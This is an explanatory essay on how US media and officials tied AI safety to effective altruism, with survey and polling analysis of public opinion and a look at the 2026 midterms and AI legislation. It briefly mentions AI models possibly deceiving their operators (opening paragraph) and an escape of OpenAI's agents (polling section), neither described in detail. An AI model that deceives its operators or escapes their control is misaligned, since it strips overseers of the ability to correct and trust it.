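The association stuck mainly because the three really do overlap. The same foundation, which Daniela Amodei's husband once ran, helped pay for the fellows, the centre behind SB 1047 and the think tank where Toner worked. A reporter needs far longer to check whether a model might deceive its operators than to check a grant or a marriage, and many readers would find the answer harder to follow.

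News stories also have to explain effective altruism, an obscure movement, in a few words, and they often describe it as a movement about AI. The summary of Gold's article describes effective altruists as people "who focus on reducing harm from the tech", which could equally describe people who work on AI safety. Gorrell describes them as a group that believes AI will wipe out humanity unless the state regulates it. Yet in the movement's own 2024 survey, AI only tied with global health for first place among causes.

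Longtermism enters the debate in the same way. Scribner, explaining the September attacks in Axios, wrote that AI safety had become a focus particularly among "longtermists", and that the idea was to weigh AI's effects on future generations. This describes longtermists accurately, but someone who learns about AI safety from it could easily conclude that AI is a worry only for people who care about the distant future.

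Effective altruists did much to create the impression that the three are one. Critics often say that the movement's introductory courses and talks led newcomers to AI risk through longtermism. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from people who objected to the habit. Alexander and Nanda both objected in 2022, which they would not have needed to do if most people had been making the case for AI risk without longtermism. The movement's own survey also listed AI under "Longtermist" in its budget question, so it is understandable that outsiders group the two together.

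Effective altruism also has no leader or spokesperson whose job is to correct the record. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP he thinks this is good, even if it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

### Two meanings of "long-term"

"Long-term AI risk" usually means danger from AI systems more capable than today's. "Long-term" here refers to when the danger might arrive, whereas longtermism is a view about whose lives count and how much. The terms sound alike, but a person can expect superintelligence in 2030 and care only about people alive now, or expect it in 2230 and care mainly about the people who will be alive then.

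The CEPS article conflates AI safety with longtermism by treating the fear of a rogue superintelligence as longtermist and placing extinction by AI "in the very far future". It objects that longtermists refuse to discount the future. Governments do discount it, partly because a future benefit may never arrive. On this argument, a remote danger should count for little today.

The objection works against distant harms. At the 7 per cent rate that Shulman and Thornley used, a death 200 years from now counts for about one 750,000th of a death today. But a death in ten years still counts for about half, and their package of safety measures passed their test at that rate. Lovely reports that the leading scientists who endorsed SB 1047 thought catastrophic risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades". CEPS could reasonably have disputed those dates, but it could not refute the scientists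 by discounting, because they weren't talking about the very far future.

Politico's 2023 line about "long-term risks" could cause the same confusion. It contrasted those risks with "more immediate rules", so a reader would naturally assume that the fellows wanted to protect people centuries from now. Some may have wanted that, but others were working on chip exports, an issue for this decade. Häggström's complaint about the labels "near-term" and "long-term" applies here too.

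### Vague words and wide alliances

The two meanings of "AI safety" add to the confusion. Semafor called the entire field "interwoven with effective altruism" and said it had developed separately from groups concerned with bias and privacy. The first claim is nearly true of work on extinction and loss of control, but false of AI safety in the wide sense, which includes engineers who test brakes. Readers who miss the difference will assume that these engineers belong to an ideological movement.

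People sometimes have a reason to leave such words vague. Andrew Critch, the Berkeley researcher whose estimates Hendrycks cites, calls a coalition a "conflationary alliance" if it grows by combining different concerns under one attractive word. For example, one person might join out of worry about extinction, another about cyberattacks and a third about chatbots harming children. All three can say they support "AI safety", so the alliance is larger than any group that insisted on a single meaning. Members have little reason to ask what the others mean, because a precise answer would show some of them that they had joined the wrong group. Critch also gives "alignment", "security" and "existential safety" as examples of words that make this easy.

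The idea explains how fears of extinction and everyday worries both came to be called "AI safety", and why sharing the name can backfire. A vague term helps a coalition attract members, but the coalition also takes on each member's opponents. When officials decided that effective altruism was un-American, campaigners who had joined because of concerns about children's use of chatbots were grouped with effective altruists.

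The idea seems to fit the other side too, although Critch doesn't apply it there. "Effective altruism" is now a single target for groups that would agree on very little about what is wrong with it: investors who dislike regulation, conservatives who dislike open borders and veganism, a defense department that dislikes limits on its contracts, and left-wing writers who dislike billionaires.

### An unfamiliar opponent

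Officials also had a political reason to attack effective altruism instead of AI safety. Members of both parties in Congress were taking up AI safety that September, so attacking safety itself would have meant attacking Republicans too. Effective altruism is obscure and has far fewer defenders, and its members are easy to caricature. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which about 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, 75 per cent were white and 69 per cent were men, with an average age of 32. Some effective altruists have argued for open borders, and opponents could quote them on social media.

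Forlini reads the campaign as an attempt to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The administration feared losing ground to China and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market lifted by AI companies. This is a journalist's interpretation, and officials may well believe what they say about the movement. But the memo supports Forlini's reading, because its author worked to collect beliefs that would repel conservatives and put very little effort into the subject of AI.

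The choice of Amodei as the target supports the same conclusion. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown. But few people would mistake Musk for an effective altruist, and directors with ties to the movement had fired Altman three years earlier, so an attack on the movement could hardly discredit either man. Amodei's personal history fit the argument, and he had already fallen out with the administration over the Pentagon contract.

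### What the network does and doesn't show

These ties are worth reporting because legislators rarely have time to study AI themselves, so they count endorsements. If a think tank, a campaign group and a fellow in a senator's office all recommend a policy, that looks like three independent opinions. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the same donor funds all three and they learned the subject from the same people, but no one can take that into account without knowing about the funding.

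Such reporting has also had practical results. According to Gorrell, Pirate Wires found that Hendrycks, while helping to write SB 1047, had launched a company that might sell the safety checks the bill would require. A week after the story appeared, Hendrycks said he would give up his stake. The public also benefited from learning that OpenAI's claim about its directors was untrue.

Opponents of the bill also had interests. Lovely reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led the campaign against it, held stakes in OpenAI and Facebook. The firm had also backed a company founded by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who warned that the bill would devastate open-source AI. Readers should know about these ties, but they don't make Li wrong about open-source AI, just as Open Philanthropy's grants don't make Hendrycks wrong about dangerous models.

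The trouble starts when people treat a proposal's tie to the movement as a rebuttal. A fair test of an objection is whether it would still apply if someone else had made the same proposal. If a group of Methodist ministers had drafted SB 1047, the complaint about vague standards and the worry about small developers would be just as strong. Hendrycks's stake in a safety company would still have been a conflict of interest if he were a minister. Tan's remark would make no sense, because it only named the movement.

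The September campaign does worse on this check than the critics of SB 1047 do. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) answered "Americanism, not effective altruism" by pointing to the $1.4 billion that GiveWell has directed to charities, which it expects to save over 340,000 lives. That is a fair defence of the movement against the charge about shrimp. But the question that week was whether to slow down AI, and someone who read only the Pentagon's post and Singer's reply would not have learned that.

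Officials did make one argument that didn't depend on who their opponents were or which of them had shared a house in 2016. They said that if the United States slowed down, China would pull ahead. This is a serious objection to a slowdown by one country, and it would apply equally if Altman or Hassabis were the only person asking for one. Answering it means discussing treaties, how far behind Chinese developers are, and whether either government could check that the other was keeping its word.

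## Whether the association changes public opinion and law

An attack on effective altruism can weaken support for AI safety only among people who connect the two. The officials who led the September campaign assumed that voters would connect them or could learn to. Until recently, at least, very few Americans could have done so, because hardly any knew what effective altruism was.

### How many people know the name

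Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12 per cent of adults would say they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term it had invented. The researchers therefore asked people who claimed to understand effective altruism to explain it. On a lenient reading of the answers, 1 to 2 per cent of adults knew what it was, and on a strict reading less than 1 per cent did. Fewer people claimed to have heard of longtermism (5 per cent) than of the invented term. MacAskill and Bostrom were about as well known as a made-up person, while one adult in five had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried.

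These figures have barely changed in years. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* reports that in October 2023 about 16 per cent would have claimed to know the term and about 3 per cent passed the lenient check, roughly the same as in May 2022. FTX collapsed between those two dates, and Altman's firing and the fight over SB 1047 came between the 2023 survey and the 2025 one. Coverage of these events seems to have taught the public very little about effective altruism, though surveys can easily miss small changes in such small shares.

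So the effective altruism label could not have reduced voters' support for AI safety much in 2025. Suppose 2 per cent of adults knew what effective altruism was and 28 per cent of them disliked it, the top of the range Rethink Priorities reports. If everyone who disliked it (0.56 per cent of adults) had turned against AI safety because of the connection, national support would have fallen by about half a percentage point.

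Awareness has probably risen since then, because cabinet officials have denounced the movement and The Economist has put it on its cover. Even if awareness had risen tenfold and the same share of those aware disliked the movement, the people who disliked it would make up less than 6 per cent of adults, and some of them would have opposed AI rules anyway.

### What people think of it once they know

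Among people who knew what effective altruism was, 65 to 70 per cent felt positive about it and 20 to 28 per cent felt negative. These percentages describe very few people, since 1 per cent of 5,600 is 56. In the first wave of the survey, *Pulse 2024*, 51 per cent of those who passed the strict check were positive and 38 per cent negative, and Rethink Priorities doesn't treat the later improvement as reliable. Singer wrote in October 2026 that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it. He helped launch the movement, but the survey results are consistent with his claim.

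People who had also heard of FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The scandal may well explain the gap, although people who follow financial news could differ in other ways.

Rethink Priorities also described effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. The description began with evidence, reasoning and cost-effective charities, and ended by mentioning "risks to the long term future, such as artificial intelligence". Of these people, 57 per cent reacted positively and 7 per cent negatively. Democrats were more favourable (67 per cent positive, 4 per cent negative) than Republicans (50 and 10). So mentioning AI did not put many people off, at least in a friendly description. People would presumably respond differently to the White House memo, which mentions shrimp and machine minds.

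Positive reactions had fallen from 64 per cent the year before, and the drop was largest among Republicans, older people and people with less education. The drop came well over a year before the September campaign, so the campaign can't have caused it.

### What the Politico poll measured

Far more people have a view on AI itself. Politico's poll of September 2026 became the standard evidence that Americans fear it. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent "significant" and 26 per cent moderate, which add up to the 63 per cent in the headlines. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority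 of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

One person may use "moderate" for a one-in-a-hundred chance and another for one in three, so the 63 per cent includes people who would disagree sharply about what to do. The 37 per cent who chose the two stronger answers are a better measure of serious alarm.

The same respondents chose between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and continuing because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. The two results are consistent if many who chose a pause would have chosen a slowdown had Public First offered one. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared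 five surveys and found that a middle option attracts many people, but that negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. In a recent Pew survey, 37 per cent chose the middle option, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. This casts some doubt on David Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the public's distrust, since these respondents had been hearing from the heads of AI companies. The answers do not measure how the warnings affected opinion.

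Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely. The higher figure of 63 per cent in Politico's later poll doesn't show that fear rose over the summer, because Politico's respondents only had to see a moderate risk of extinction, and a person can see a moderate risk of something unlikely.

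### Why rising concern doesn't show that the attacks failed

Forlini wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited the Politico figure. But that poll came too early to show what effect the campaign had. Public First conducted the interviews from 13 to 15 September, when the attacks were just starting, and Trump called the danger a hoax on the 14th.

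Later polls show that Americans are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, and that people worried even more about humans using AI to harm others. A week later, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported on another national poll, by AP-NORC. But the escape of OpenAI's agents, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the AI companies' calls for a slowdown were also raising concern.

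Suppose those events alone would have raised concern among Republicans by ten points, and the attacks lowered it by six. Pollsters would then record a rise of four points, and a journalist could report that the attacks had backfired even though they had reduced concern. Measuring the effect of the attacks requires an estimate of what people would have thought without them.

Officials were speaking mainly to their own side, so if the attacks worked, Republicans should have become less worried relative to Democrats, who saw the same news. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported almost no gap between the parties in a 2025 survey. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reported a gap on whether any technology might end humanity, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a larger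 one on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. All three surveys came before the campaign.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, both cover the days after it started. The second deserves less weight because it doesn't name the pollster.

| Share who | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
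|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Worry that a technology will end humanity (YouGov) | Before the campaign | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Say government has done too little on AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Before the campaign | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| See at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 September 2026 | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
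| Put AI safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 15–16 September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Call the risks of AI very serious (YouGov) | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The gap varies far more with the question asked than with the date. It was 24 points on one question before the campaign and 24 points on another after the campaign began, so the table contains no evidence that the campaign widened the gap.

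Polls can show a trend only if they repeat a question in the same words. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this possibility. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Liberals' concern rose sharply while conservatives' barely changed, though both groups had lived through the same three years of AI progress.

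Something seems to have held down conservatives' concern about AI, and Republican leaders' enthusiasm for the technology is a plausible cause. But that enthusiasm is much older than the attacks on effective altruism, and nobody can separate the effects of the two using only the first and last poll results. A Republican president who called the danger a hoax would still have swayed some Republicans if effective altruism had never existed.

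### Experiments with words

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign the messages people see. In a reply to Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill described early experiments in which Rethink Priorities tested messages on educated members of the public. Messages about longtermism did about as well as those about existential risk. None of the three best messages mentioned AI. One said the pandemic had shown the need to prepare for threats to humanity's long-term future, another warned of the odds that your children or grandchildren would face a disaster, and the third was about leaving a good future to "the children of their children".

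The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did considerably better than "existential risk". This counts somewhat against Alexander's advice to drop longtermism when talking to the public, since people evidently like hearing about future generations, even if they may dislike the philosophical term. MacAskill noted that small changes in wording matter a great deal. "We care about future generations" and "we care about the unborn" mean nearly the same thing, but to an American the second sounds like a position on abortion.

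When the researchers asked which of about ten risks the government should prepare for, AI came last. MacAskill, writing in 2022, thought we could learn little from this result, and we can learn even less from it now because it predates ChatGPT.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people cared much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

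This is strong evidence against the distraction charge as it applies to ordinary readers, and it agrees with the smaller experiment by Friedrich that Häggström cites. It doesn't settle whether a senator with time for only one AI bill, or a newspaper with space for only one AI story, might neglect bias to deal with extinction, since they have less room for competing concerns than a reader does.

Nobody appears to have tested whether linking an AI policy to effective altruism changes public support for it. A pollster could easily do this by describing the same bill to everyone, one that requires independent safety tests for the most powerful models, and varying only its backers. Some people would read that "AI safety groups" support the bill, and others that "groups linked to effective altruism" do. A third group could read the second version along with a sentence from the September attacks,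 and a fourth could read that Trump opposes the bill, with no mention of the movement. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the attack on effective altruism adds anything to the effect of the president's disapproval.

The pollster would need about 4,400 people in each group, more than twice Politico's entire sample, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in support from 50 to 47 per cent. My guess is that the label alone would have a very small effect, since so few people recognise it, and that the effect would be larger among Republicans who also read the attack.

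### Voters, the midterms and Congress

The Annenberg figure of 53 per cent indicates that most Republican voters wanted more AI regulation before the campaign, and there is little sign that they changed their minds. In Quinnipiac's poll at the end of September, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the following week in which most voters wanted new regulations. In the unsigned poll, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI. Another 42 per cent were unsure about his AI policy, so either side may be able to persuade them.

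Support this broad doesn't necessarily produce laws, because voters may agree with a policy without caring much about it. In Jain's survey, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, while 25 per cent thought AI would probably end humanity but didn't name it. A legislator who ignored those voters on AI would have had little to fear from them in June.

By November candidates in both parties were talking about AI. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, they campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. People can care about these issues without accepting effective altruism or holding a view about extinction. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the AI industry's campaign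 groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well, but that AI probably decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures.

Pro-safety groups had a good election despite the attacks on effective altruism, but it is harder to tell whether the attacks hurt them. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so a group could improve its record simply by backing more Democrats, and the Democratic wins would have hidden a modest loss of Republican votes.

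The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer. The dispute over its content has already moved past the September slogans. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Anthropic, which Trump's allies call the heart of effective altruism, was therefore in dispute with AI safety advocates about how strict the law should be. A member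 of Congress who judged both bills by their connection to the movement would miss that disagreement.

Any bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Overriding a veto would require Republican votes, so the views of a few dozen Republican legislators could matter more than a shift of several points in national opinion.

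### Officials, donors and recruits

Those legislators, their staff and the president's advisers are much more likely than voters to know what effective altruism is, and each has more influence over policy than many mildly suspicious citizens. A person close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Dario Amodei embodies a "globalist approach to innovation" at odds with the president's agenda. White House staff had been wary of Amodei for months before the September memo, so the memo did not create the dislike. Curi and Caputo note that some officials had set aside their complaints about Anthropic earlier in the year. The label may therefore make cooperation harder, but not impossible when officials want something.

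The association has had less effect on funding. Curi and Caputo described the attacks as a worry for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, but the listing set a record. Investors evidently cared more about the company's sales. The effect on donors is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving increased its AI grants during 2026, but its founders chose the cause long ago and know the movement well. A new donor without that history might prefer a group that has never been connected to effective altruism, and nobody would record the grant that other groups lost as a result.

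Anthropic's repeated denials suggest that it thinks the association harms it, though it might also deny the connection because the description is wrong. The Amodeis have denied it, and Curi and Caputo quote Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write the principles for the company's model Claude, saying that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

The effective altruism label can attract job applicants as well as put them off. In the 2025 survey by Rethink Priorities, awareness of effective altruism was highest among people aged 25 to 45 and rose with income and education. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know what it was, and graduates of a group of elite universities knew it better than other graduates. AI companies and research groups recruit heavily from these groups. Most people who know the movement like it, so many applicants will count the connection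 in an employer's favour. The minority who dislike it may never apply. The field needs lawyers, security experts and conservatives who can talk to a Republican Congress, and it can't easily tell which of them it has lost because of the label.
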